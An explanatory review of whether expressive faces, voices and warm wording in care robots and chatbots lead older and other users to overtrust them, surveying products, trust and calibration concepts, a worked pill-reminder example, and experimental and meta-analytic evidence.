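# Expressive faces and voices in care robots, and whether users trust them too much

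## Care robots, and what it means to trust one the right amount

A care robot helps look after older, ill, disabled or young people by providing physical help, reminders, monitoring or company. Many care robots are also social robots, designed to interact as people do, through speech, gaze, gesture or facial expression. They greet users by name, nod, apologise or smile on a screen. Expressiveness is this display of emotion or attention, whether through a face or only through tone of voice and wording.

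People who live with care robots often depend on them for important things, such as getting the right tablet at the right time. Psychologists have long described a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait, such as warmth, raises the rating of another, such as competence. If the effect carries over to robots, a kind manner could lead users to think a robot is more dependable than it is and to stop checking it. That is plausible, but the experiments so far give mixed results, and many of them are small. Part of the trouble is that researchers use the word "trust" to mean several different things.

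### What care robots do today

Masala and Giorgi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, separate service robots, which do practical jobs such as cleaning, fetching or helping someone move, from social robots, which offer conversation, mental exercise and company. Service robots have proved harder to develop, and machines that lift, bathe or dress a frail person remain mostly prototypes, although automatic pill dispensers have moved from pharmacies into homes. In Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), Cardiff University researchers Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis judge that current technology is best at monitoring and prompting. The mistakes that today's care robots can make are therefore largely mistakes of information, such as a missed reminder, a wrong answer or an alarm that fails to sound.

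ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is among the best-known care robots. It has a voice and moves its body but has no face. It looks like a small table lamp beside a touch screen, and Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* describes an "eyeless head that lights up and swivels". It also starts conversations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Forget Gen Z* that it can light up and speak when someone enters the room, suggest stretches and give medication reminders. An 88-year-old user told him that it was like having somebody living with you. In *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), Intuition Robotics says that ElliQ is "in thousands of homes" in the United States and reports an average of 60 interactions a day among users in one pilot. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme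 for Americans on low incomes, now pays for the device in Washington State. Fierce Healthcare lists fall-risk assessments and alerts to clinicians among the functions that the company added over the past year.

Hyodol, a soft South Korean doll with pigtails, is at the affectionate end of the range. It reminds its owner about meals and medicines, asks her to hold its hand, and tells her it loves her. Company head Kim Ji-hee said in Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) that she wanted a grandchild-like companion that depends on its user, because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them. The company counts about 14,500 dolls in use, but 구 (2026), in *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, reports only about 500 across 185 local governments. That would be fewer than three dolls each, so the smaller number is probably a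 mistake or a count of something narrower.

The most widely distributed care robots do relatively little. New York State had given older adults more than 31,000 animatronic cats and dogs by mid-2024, according to Herndon's *Paws-itive Companions*. A robotic cat offers comfort but not advice, so its owner has little opportunity to overestimate its accuracy. Hospitals use robots for errands. Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre robot at an Italian hospital, can bring a patient water, show the way to treatment or stand in for a doctor working remotely (Agence France-Presse, *'Alter-Ego'*, Digital Journal, 2026).

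Stretch 4 is a wheeled robot with googly eyes on a screen. A University of New Hampshire laboratory placed one with a couple in their home, where it prompts the husband, who has dementia, to eat, drink and exercise. In ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), Momotaz Begum, who runs the laboratory, recalled that focus groups likened the robot to a coat hanger, and concluded that "the look doesn't matter". Aaron Edsinger, who heads the manufacturer, argued that a humanoid look would set expectations too high. These views are compatible, because Begum was talking about whether people accept a robot and Edsinger about what they expect it to be able to do. Overtrust depends on those expectations, and people can accept a robot without expecting more of it.

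Much of the experimental evidence comes from a different set of robots, which laboratories can buy and program:

- Pepper is a wheeled humanoid, shorter than an adult, that moves its arms and head but not its face. The French company Aldebaran sold about 17,000 before it stopped production in 2020 or 2021, by the count in The Robot Report.
- NAO is Aldebaran's smaller, two-legged humanoid, also with a fixed face, and about 20,000 went to buyers. Aldebaran went into receivership in 2025, but Maxtronics, the new owner's French subsidiary, continues to develop and sell NAO for schools, hospitals and senior homes.
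- Kebbi Air is a small robot from the Taiwanese company NUWA Robotics that shows faces on a 7-inch screen and gestures with 12 motors, as its reseller Tegakari describes.
- Furhat is a robotic head with a face projected onto a mask, so that researchers can change its expression freely. Pharmacists in Finland tried it for answering questions about medicines, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*.

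Some of these robots are also sold for use in care. NUWA Robotics' *介護福祉施設向け AIコミュニケーションロボットのご紹介* (2025), a Japanese brochure for care homes, advertises Kebbi's manner and competence together, claiming in a single sentence that it expresses emotion richly and can handle any topic.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Most work on trust in machines goes back to John Lee and Katrina See, who studied how people use automation. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that grew out of a 2020 workshop, quotes their definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The vulnerability is essential, because people who risk nothing, such as when they ask a robot for a joke, hardly need to trust it, while they do need to trust it if they swallow the tablet it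 names.

For care robots, a slightly narrower definition of trust works better. Trust is a user's belief that the robot will do what is needed when the user could be harmed if it doesn't. Unlike an attitude, a belief can be true or false, so it can be compared with the robot's reliability, which is how often the robot does its task correctly. Reliance is the user's behavior, such as following the robot's advice or skipping a check. Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but not always. A man who can no longer read small print may rely on a reminder robot he doesn't trust, and a retired nurse may trust the robot but still read every label out of habit.

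Calibrated trust matches the robot's actual reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust exceeds what that reliability warrants, and undertrust falls short of it. According to Aroyo and colleagues, Lee and See defined overtrust as poor calibration between a person's trust and a system's capabilities, though that wording would also cover undertrust. The roboticist Alan Wagner and his colleagues gave a more informative definition based on risk, in which a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the harm a failure would do, the chance that the robot will fail, or both. A robot's gentle manner could affect either judgement. A user might think "it never gets this wrong" or "nothing this sweet could do me much harm", and these errors call for different corrections.

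Two related terms, automation bias and complacency, come from older research on autopilots and factories. Automation bias is the tendency to overestimate what a technology can do. Complacency is a loss of vigilance, as when a pilot stops checking the instruments. Aroyo and colleagues treat overtrust as more active than complacency, because an overtrusting person assumes the machine has an ability it lacks.

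Trust in a robot can also be divided into competence trust, the belief that it is able and reliable, and social trust, the belief that it means well, keeps its word or is safe to confide in. A 78-year-old Hyodol owner told AFP that people had hurt her and that with the doll "I never get hurt". Her social trust may be correct, since the doll will not insult her, but it has no bearing on whether the doll will remind her of the right medicine. The disputed claim about expressive robots is that social trust in them increases competence trust. Masala and Giorgi conclude from the research on older adults that trust depends on both perceived warmth and reliable performance, and that reliability matters more in sensitive tasks. They cite an experiment in which a robot's social behaviour did not make up for an error with medication.

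### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. Participants rate how far they agree, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, that a robot is reliable, honest or friendly. A careful questionnaire can separate competence trust from social trust, but if all the items are added into a single score, a robot that users merely like more can appear to be one that they trust more. Ratings alone also cannot establish that anyone trusts a robot too much, because a rating of 6 out of 7 for "reliable" cannot be compared directly with a success rate of 98%.

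In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 35 people aged 70 or over talk with a human and with Navel, a 72-centimetre robot with expressive screen eyes. They filmed participants' faces, measured their heart rates by radar and gave them a questionnaire. Overall stress did not differ significantly between the two partners, and heart rates were slightly lower with the robot. This is decent evidence that the robot did not alarm anyone, but it doesn't show whether participants trusted the robot's competence, because people can be at ease with a machine that they expect to make mistakes. The questionnaire about the robot covered friendliness, calm and apparent safety but not accuracy. The study also used a Wizard of Oz design, in which a hidden experimenter chose the robot's replies from a script, so the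 researchers determined its error rate.

Advice-taking tasks come closer to measuring behaviour. The participant gives an answer, the robot suggests another, and the researcher records whether the participant switches. For numerical answers, a standard index is the weight of advice, which is the distance the participant moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the psychologist Ilaria Gaudiello and her co-workers found that people tend to change their answers to match a robot's suggestions. But deferring to a better-informed adviser is sensible, so separating good judgement from overtrust requires a mix of trials in which the robot is right and trials in which it is wrong. Politeness and low stakes also make the results harder to interpret, since agreeing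 with a robot about a quiz question has no consequences.

Checking behaviour, meaning how often a user reads the label, opens the dispenser or rings the pharmacist, is the measure of trust most closely related to harm in care. But people check, or fail to check, for reasons other than trust. Reading a label takes effort and decent eyesight, and a participant who knows that a researcher is watching will probably check more than usual.

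Measures of trust can also contradict one another. In an experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues, which Aroyo and colleagues summarise, participants rated a robot that behaved erratically as less reliable and less trustworthy, yet they were just as willing to carry out its odd requests. Researchers would have concluded from the questionnaire alone that participants had adjusted their trust well, and from the behaviour alone that they had noticed nothing.

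### Calibration as a difference

To compare trust with reliability, both need the same unit. The simplest choice is a probability. For a given task, let p_user be the user's estimate of the chance that the robot is right and p_true the actual chance. Then:

calibration gap = p_user − p_true

The gap between how well a user thinks a robot does a task and how well it actually does it is positive for overtrust, negative for undertrust, and zero for calibrated trust. The same user can overestimate a robot on medicines and underestimate it on the weather, so averaging the gaps across tasks could give a misleading zero.

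The formula shows that a higher trust rating for an expressive robot does not by itself prove overtrust. Suppose a plain robot and a smiling one both name the right pill 98 times in 100. If users estimate the plain robot's accuracy at 90% and the smiling one's at 96%, the smile has raised trust by six points and improved calibration, narrowing the gap from −8 points to −2. If the estimates are instead 97% and 99.5%, the smile has raised trust by only 2.5 points but moved users from slight undertrust to overtrust. An experimenter who reported only the rise in trust would wrongly rank the first case as worse.

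The robot must also be equally reliable in both conditions. Expressive features sometimes improve performance. A robot that turns its head and waits for eye contact may get its reminder across more often than one that speaks without checking whether anyone is there, and extra trust in it is then accurate. If reliability is equal and trust ratings still rise, the experimenter has shown that the robot's manner raised trust without any difference in performance. That is worrying where users already trust the robot enough. To call it overtrust, the experimenter must still ask users to estimate the robot's reliability in the same units used to measure it, then compare the two figures.

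### An invented pill reminder

All the numbers in this example are invented. A reminder robot announces which pill to take, twice a day, 730 doses a year. It names the wrong pill 2 times in 100, which makes 14.6 errors a year. The user can check the pill against the label, and a check catches 90% of errors. The number of errors that get through is then:

doses × error rate × (1 − share of doses checked × share of errors caught)

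A user who always checks lets through 730 × 0.02 × 0.10, or about 1.5 errors a year. Another user finds the robot kind and checks only a fifth of the time, so she catches 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the errors and lets through about 12 a year. She takes roughly eight times as many wrong pills, although the robot is equally accurate in both homes.

Whether the second user is being foolish depends on the robot's error rate. If it erred 2 times in 1,000, her occasional checks would let through about 1.2 errors a year, fewer than the diligent user has with the worse robot. Her habit would suit that better robot. The harm comes from the mismatch between her trust and the robot's real error rate. At the real rate, about one check in 56 prevents a wrong pill. If she believes that the robot is right 99.9% of the time, she expects only about one check in 1,100 to do so, and skipping most of them seems reasonable.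 Her calibration gap is only 1.9 percentage points, which a five-point questionnaire would almost certainly miss.

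## How a robot's face and movements change what people think it can do

For a robot's smile to make someone stop reading pill labels, the person has to respond to the robot socially, decide that it is kind, and then expect it to be right more often because it is kind. Researchers have reasonable evidence for the first two steps but much less for the last, which matters most for overtrust.

### From a face to a belief about ability

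The usual explanation for the social response is the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people mindlessly applied human social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) explains the theory's evolutionary reasoning. Until recently only living things gave social signals, so human brains react to those signals quickly and automatically, and computers have not existed long enough to change that. If this is right, a user who doesn't believe her robot likes her could still respond to its smile.

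One of the founding experiments, in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. Students took a lesson on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who rated the lesson on the same computer gave it 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 from those who used an identical one next door, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. Each group had only ten students. Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. She suspects that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them.

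A desktop computer has no face, so her result provides little direct evidence about robots. She also concedes that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. But if novelty drives the response, a care robot's face will have the most influence soon after the robot arrives. The face experiments described below all measured first impressions. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a related proposal that people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually develop separate habits for dealing with them.

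There is less doubt that a new robot's face provokes some kind of social response. *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (Robohub, 2026) describes a University of Glasgow study in which 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that overlaid different faces and voices on Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a tail. Faces conveyed emotion and created a sense of connection better than sounds did. The volunteers ranked the designs for emotion, empathy and how well face and voice suited the robot, but not for trust.

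Psychologists such as Susan Fiske argue that people judge strangers on warmth (does this person mean well?) and competence (can this person do it?). A smile mainly signals warmth, and it affects judgements of competence only if there is a halo effect. In *When Trustworthiness Meets Face*, Song and Luximon (2024) note that people may read a warm human smile as a sign of capability and confidence as well as friendliness. They add that nobody has established whether robots' faces work the same way.

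### A machine-like look as a sign of accuracy

According to a rival account, a friendly face could lower trust in a robot's accuracy. People often assume that machines are more precise, objective and secure than humans, a rule of thumb called the machine heuristic. *Machine Heuristic* (2019) describes an experiment in which 160 people made airline reservations and were more willing to give their credit card number to a machine agent than to a human one. Penn State's own report on the study links the effect to people who already trusted machines.

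The heuristic can also lower trust in machines. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive version, the belief that machines are accurate, from a negative one, the belief that they can't make nuanced judgements. Trust seems to depend a good deal on which version comes to mind. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, an experiment with 291 American adults, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust in fact-checkers depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive version.

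This suggests that whether a face helps a care robot should depend on the task. Naming the right pill requires accuracy, so a plain box with a screen might seem more dependable than a smiling robot. The box would be at a disadvantage in comforting someone who is upset, which requires judgement. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments compared software with people or with other kinds of software, and none compared a plain robot with an expressive one.

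In a more recent study, *Calm beats cute*, Buchem, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2026) did compare robot designs. They showed 126 people online a video of Neffy, a small tabletop robot that guides breathing exercises, and then pictures of it in four styles. The machine-like design scored lowest on every measure, including competence. But breathing exercises are soothing, so the machine heuristic would be weakest for this kind of task. Repeating the comparison with a robot that reads out test results would be more informative.

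### How large the effect is

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) is a meta-analysis that averaged the results of experiments published up to May 2020, giving larger studies more weight. Each experiment compared a more lifelike or human-like version of some cue with a more mechanical one. Across 44 comparisons involving 4,147 people, the overall correlation between lifelike cues and trust was 0.14 to 0.17.

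They give a range because some experimenters reported only that a result was "not significant", without figures. Counting those results as zero gives the lower number, which probably understates the effect, and leaving them out gives the higher one, which probably overstates it.

| Cue | Comparisons (unreported results as zero / left out) | People | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cues | 44 / 35 | 4,147 / 3,432 | 0.14 / 0.17 |
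| Overall appearance | 13 / 11 | 912 / 789 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| Face and gaze | 6 / 4 | 473 / 293 | 0.17 / 0.28 |
| Movement | 8 / 4 | 567 / 360 | 0.20 / 0.31 |

Voice and wording also had small positive effects. Overall appearance, such as a human-like rather than a mechanical body, may have no effect, since the confidence interval includes zero. Xu and colleagues suggest four possible reasons, including the machine heuristic and the unease that almost-human machines can cause.

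A correlation runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), and by convention 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in trust ratings associated with the cue, which is 2 to 3% for the overall correlation of 0.14 to 0.17. If lifelike cues had no effect, someone who met the lifelike version of a robot would have a 50% chance of giving a higher trust rating than someone who met the mechanical version. With the overall correlation, the chance is about 58 to 60%, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. For face and gaze it is 60 to 66%. On a seven-point scale where ratings typically vary by 1.2 points, the overall effect is 0.3 to 0.4 of a point.

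A shift that small could still matter, as the pill-reminder example showed. But we cannot calculate the gap between people's trust and the robots' reliability from Xu and colleagues' correlation, because participants did not estimate how often the robots were right and the meta-analysis does not compare trust with reliability. The extra trust could be overtrust or a correction of undertrust.

The categories are also broader than their names suggest. Of the six comparisons in the face group, only two varied emotional expression. Others tested whether the robot made eye contact, or whether it had a face at all. In the movement group, 156 of the 360 people behind the higher figure took part in a single experiment comparing smooth with shaky movement. Shaking is a sign of poor control, so trusting a shaky robot less is sensible and has little to do with warmth. A comparison with 110 people tested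 meaningful gestures against other movements, which is closer to what designers mean by expressiveness. Its correlation was about 0.24.

Xu and colleagues define trust as perceived competence or reliability, but the experimenters variously measured trustworthiness, credibility and even "perceived ethics". Where an experimenter measured emotional and rational trust separately, Xu and colleagues averaged the two. It's therefore impossible to tell from the pooled figure whether lifelike cues raise competence trust, social trust or both. One of the 44 comparisons was between a robot that made errors and one that didn't, a difference in reliability rather than manner. Xu and colleagues also excluded five articles because they measured trust through behaviour.

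Two findings suggest that the effect could be larger than average in care. Lifelike cues raised trust more when the robot was in the room than when people saw it on a screen, and less in samples of university students. Care robots are physically present, and few of the people who live with them are students. The average age of participants made no significant difference. However, these are comparisons between studies, and the studies with physical robots may have differed in other ways.

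Xu and colleagues also examined social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, which is close to the first step in the chain. Across 25 comparisons the correlation was 0.17 to 0.18, about the same as for trust. The correlation for faces was much higher, at 0.69, but it came from a single experiment with 24 people.

### Experiments that change only the face

Changing only the face is the cleanest way to find out what it contributes. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, did this with Furhat, a robotic head with a projected face. They tested whether babyish features, which make people seem more trustworthy, do the same for a robot. At the University of Sheffield, 32 people sat opposite the robot while it displayed eight faces in turn, each with a different combination of large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and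 thick or thin eyebrows.

After each change, participants rated the robot on five statements, including "I can trust the robot" and "The robot is reliable". They also chose how many tokens to risk in a Trust Game, in which a player hands tokens to a partner, the tokens multiply in value, and the partner decides how many to give back. Participants never learned how many tokens the robot returned, so that its behaviour with one face could not affect how they treated the next.

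Round eyes raised the average rating from 3.75 to 4.31 out of 7, and participants also risked more tokens on round-eyed faces. Large eyes made almost no difference overall (4.05 versus 4.01), and some participants called them "very intense" or "alien in appearance".

The robot had not performed any task, so participants could judge its reliability only from its face. Their answers on all five statements, from "deceptive" to "reliable", were correlated closely enough for Barrow and Moore to average them into one score. This could be a halo effect, or participants may have had no information about reliability and repeated their general impression five times. The Trust Game can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on whether a player expects the partner to be generous, which is social trust.

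Song and Luximon's experiment was larger but less lifelike. They showed each of 211 online workers one of six pictures of a robot, with round or narrow eyes and a mouth that turned up, turned down or stayed neutral. Participants rated the robot on five words, such as "honest" and "convincing", using a nine-point scale. Round eyes again scored higher than narrow ones, averaging 6.02 against 5.51. The smiling robot scored about the same as the neutral one, 6.16 against 6.15, but the robot with a downturned mouth scored only 5.02.

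When an experiment compares a happy robot with an unhappy one, as *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport* does with older adults and the small robot Kebbi, people's dislike of the unhappy face could account for the whole difference. The two studies of emotional expression in Xu and colleagues' meta-analysis are consistent with this. In one, an on-screen character that smiled had only a slight advantage over a neutral one (a correlation of about 0.16). The other compared a pleasant face with one whose mouth turned down, and the correlation was about 0.44. Two studies with different machines are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, smiling may be less of a danger than it seems, and a neutral face may earn just as much trust.

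The robot did nothing useful in either of those face experiments, but *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) tested one that helped people take their blood pressure. A wheeled robot called Peoplebot came into the room, talked each of 30 people, mostly in their early twenties, through putting on a blood-pressure cuff, and read out the result. Everyone did this three times, once with a human-like face on the robot's screen, once with a blank-eyed silver face, and once with just the words "healthcare robot".

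The human-like face made the robot seem more sociable and amiable. Participants also thought that it had more of a mind, including more ability to think, recognise emotions and communicate. Eighteen of the 30 liked this version best. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy. The robot's average trustworthiness score out of 3 was 2.70 with no face, 2.63 with the silver face and 2.57 with the human-like one, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

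This is the best evidence that a face can make a healthcare robot more likeable without making it more trusted, but it has two weaknesses. The faceless robot scored close to the maximum, so a face had little room to improve on it. Broadbent and colleagues also measured trustworthiness by asking people to choose between words such as "honest" and "dishonest", and none of the choices concerned whether the blood-pressure reading was right. Participants' comments support both rival accounts. One wrote that the human-like face looked like a real doctor's and seemed "serious/reliable", while another thought the faceless robot was "in some ways more honest because there isn't a face".

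A more human face doesn't always make people trust a robot more. In an online survey, Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, showed 74 people edited pictures of a robot called Canbot, and participants trusted a cartoon face more than a human one.

### Whether warmth spills over into competence

In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021), Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of trust by varying them independently. In two online experiments, people watched short videos of Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, during a shell game, where a player hides an object under one of three cups and shuffles them.

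In the first experiment, with 155 people, Pepper guessed the right cup either three times out of four or once out of four, which is worse than the one in three expected from random guessing. In half of the videos the robot had a name, spoke aloud and pointed to its choice. In the other half it was nameless and silent, and its answers appeared on its tablet. Participants' willingness to rely on the robot, rated on a seven-point scale, averaged 3.03 for the more successful version and 2.10 for the less successful one. The name, voice and gestures had no significant effect on trust.

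In the second experiment, 157 people watched the robot advise a player. The warm robot sympathised when the player lost, gave good advice and cheered when the player won. The cold one belittled the player, gave misleading advice and gloated. People trusted the warm robot more, 3.40 against 2.90, and again the human-like features made no significant difference. This shows that warmth can raise trust, but in this experiment warmth meant being on the player's side. It is reasonable to rely less on an adviser after watching it mislead people, so a halo effect isn't needed to explain the difference. The experiment did not test whether a kindly expression raises trust when the robot's advice stays the same.

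Christoforakos and colleagues came closer to testing the halo effect in an unplanned analysis. In the first experiment, people rated the robot with a name, voice and gestures as more competent than the silent one, 3.79 against 3.35 on a seven-point scale, although both had similar success rates. Actual success had about three times as much effect on the same ratings. The difference between the robots only just reached significance, and it may not be a halo effect, because a robot that can speak and point does have more abilities than one that shows text on a tablet. People may have been right to rate it higher, unless they also expected it to find the object more often.

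In both experiments, people who found the robot warmer also tended to find it more competent, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.41. A halo effect would produce that pattern, but so would a general fondness for robots that raises every rating. Buchem and colleagues' results do not fit a simple halo effect, because their participants rated the animal-like version of the breathing robot warmest but the calm, meditative humanoid most competent and most trustworthy.

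## How a robot's voice and wording change what people think it can do

ElliQ, Pepper and NAO cannot smile, so much of their warmth has to come from speech. Designers can change how human the voice sounds, its accent, its emotional tone and its wording. Emotional tone comes from pitch, pace and the change in sound that people hear when a speaker smiles. Wording can be sympathetic, reassuring or confident. Changing the accent doesn't alter the information the robot gives, but changing the wording may, especially when the robot speaks through a large language model, a program that composes sentences instead of playing back a script.

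### Human voices, synthetic voices and accents

Lifelike voices seem to raise trust a little. In the same meta-analysis used above for faces and movement, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between a more lifelike voice and trust, across eight comparisons involving 1,456 people. Five compared a human voice with a synthetic one, and two compared a voice with text. Only two of the eight involved a robot, while the rest used software such as on-screen characters and phone assistants. One experiment with a virtual assistant included 640 of the people and had a correlation of 0.07.

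These experiments date from 2020 or earlier, when synthetic voices were easier to recognise. Xu and colleagues suggest that better speech software had already narrowed the difference by then, so a human-sounding voice probably sets a robot apart even less today. They also describe an experiment in which people confided less in an on-screen character when its voice did not match its face, such as a human voice with a machine-like face. The experiment concerned social trust, but it suggests that a very human voice could reduce trust in a robot that looks like a lamp.

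People also attach stereotypes to accents. Listeners often think speakers of the standard language sound more intelligent and dialect speakers sound friendlier or more familiar. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot with a standard British accent more credible than robots with regional ones. In a 2024 study, Kühne, Herbold and colleagues showed 120 German speakers, aged 32 on average, an online video of a NAO robot speaking either standard German or the Berlin dialect, and measured how competent and trustworthy it seemed. Some people liked the dialect, while others preferred standard German.

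In a University of Potsdam article (2025), Katharina Kühne nevertheless draws on the study to suggest dialect for robots that talk to older people in need of care and standard German for sales robots, because "Competence is more important in sales consultations, trust in a nursing home". She seems to mean social trust, and for a robot that only keeps people company the advice is reasonable. But residents need to judge a robot's competence correctly if it also reminds them about medicines, and a familiar accent gives them no information about that. The people who watched the video were also decades younger than most care home residents.

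### An audible smile

Only one of the eight voice comparisons tested emotional tone, but it had the largest effect. In an experiment by Torre, Goslin and White, 110 people in the United Kingdom judged the trustworthiness of a computer agent with either a smiling or a neutral voice. The correlation was about 0.39 in favour of the smiling voice, which means that someone who heard the smiling voice had roughly a 73% chance of giving a higher rating than someone who heard the neutral one. Without this experiment, the average effect for voice falls from 0.13 to about 0.10.

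An audible smile may be a stronger cue than a visible one, which added little or nothing in the face experiments. But the evidence for the audible smile comes from a single experiment, which used a software agent rather than a robot. Participants also rated trustworthiness in general, so the result does not show that they expected the smiling voice to be right more often.

Some older adults want a robot with an expressive voice. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) describes four workshops in Sweden with 28 people aged 65 and over. Participants wanted the robot's intonation to fit the conversation, such as sounding happy when congratulating someone on a new grandchild. They also wanted it to express joy and sorrow in words, for example after a bereavement. They wanted the same robot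 to remind them of doctor's appointments, explain diagnoses and settle disputed facts during games with friends. If an expressive voice does make people trust a robot's competence more, that extra trust could do harm in these tasks.

The participants had only watched a researcher talk with the robot for two minutes, so they were describing what they wished for. Irfan and colleagues also slowed the robot's speech to 80% of its normal speed so that older listeners could follow it. If the slower speech helps listeners understand more reminders, they are right to trust that voice more, just as they are right to trust a robot more when it waits for eye contact.

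### Friendly wording and a doctor's title

Wording had a larger average effect than voice in the meta-analysis, with a correlation of 0.22 across seven comparisons and 510 people. The comparisons tested different things. One compared an error-prone robot with an error-free one, and the average falls to about 0.20 without it. Another, with 81 people in Germany, compared warm and plain wording from the robot Pepper and found a correlation of 0.15.

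The most relevant experiment for care is Zhong and Ma (2022), *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*. They asked 106 people in Panzhihua, China, aged 72 on average, to put scripted questions about diet, exercise and illness to a voice assistant. In this Wizard of Oz study, the experimenter played recorded answers through a loudspeaker. Half the participants heard plain answers, and the other half heard the same answers with small talk, encouragement and expressions of concern. Everyone used two versions of the assistant, an ordinary "Xiao Li" and a "Doctor Li", who appeared as a cartoon character with a medical uniform and an introduction card.

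The chatty wording raised trust in the assistant's ability from 3.83 to 4.20. Zhong and Ma asked about ability and integrity separately, so their ability score is a closer measure of competence trust than anything in the face experiments. The difference was 0.75 among people who had never used digital devices, but only three of them heard the chatty version and eight the plain one. It was 0.23 among those who used devices one to seven times a week, by far the largest group.

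The doctor's title had a slightly larger effect than the friendliness. Doctor Li scored 4.25 for ability and Xiao Li 3.78, although their answers were the same. One participant explained, "After all, she graduated from a medical university and has experience." The participant had formed this false belief about a loudspeaker from a picture and a job title.

Zhong and Ma cannot say whether the extra trust was overtrust, because they did not ask participants to estimate the assistant's accuracy or include any deliberately wrong answers. Some answers came from traditional beliefs about food, such as a warning against eating lamb with chestnuts, and the experiment did not examine how often the assistant was right. The chatty version also gave more information, so some participants may have rated it higher because it appeared to know more. When asked whether tomatoes were good for diabetes, for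 example, it added that they were nutritious and that it knew of many other suitable foods.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of wording raise trust. Their 115 participants, mostly of student age, typed questions to a chatbot. For about half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the rest, they varied two kinds of empathy in the same way. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Nearly all the benefit of warmth came from moving from minimal to medium, so a moderately friendly robot may gain as much trust as an effusive one.

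Kadambi and colleagues compared two kinds of empathy in a chatbot. Recognising what the user feels, as in "you sound worried about the new tablets", raised trust by about half a point. Claiming to share the feeling made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. This is encouraging for designers who worry about emotional deception, since users could apparently trust a robot just as much if it didn't pretend to be sad. The competence result needs more careful interpretation, because a chatbot instructed to seem incompetent probably gave worse answers, and people were right to trust it less.

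### Whether warm wording changes what people do

The experiments above measured ratings, but *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured behaviour. Its 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions with suggestions from a chatbot, half of them deliberately wrong. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one but began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, emotional words and a friendly offer of further help.

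People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The odds of agreeing roughly doubled, so someone who would have accepted a neutral chatbot's wrong answer half the time would have accepted a warm chatbot's about two-thirds of the time. Agreement with correct answers rose by almost as much, but the increase just missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

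Any effect on how many questions people got right was too small to detect. This is unsurprising, because the chatbot was right exactly half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. With a robot that is right 98 times in 100, the extra agreement would help far more often than it hurt. But people would also be more likely to accept the two wrong answers, and in medicine those can matter most.

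Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for every question and 63 never doing so. People who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to check.

Even people with health training accept wrong answers from a fluent chatbot. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied how Indian community health workers responded to chatbots with different styles of wording. It reports that in clear-cut cases, the workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones. The difference of 26 percentage points is a simple measure of how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones. Someone who judged every answer correctly would score 100, and someone who followed every answer would score 0.

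Warm wording can also make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read an expert recommendation about flood defences in a fictional city and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral and did not tailor its explanations to the user's background. Adding greetings, praise and emojis without tailoring made it less persuasive, but had no detectable effect on whether people changed their decision. In every version, most people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

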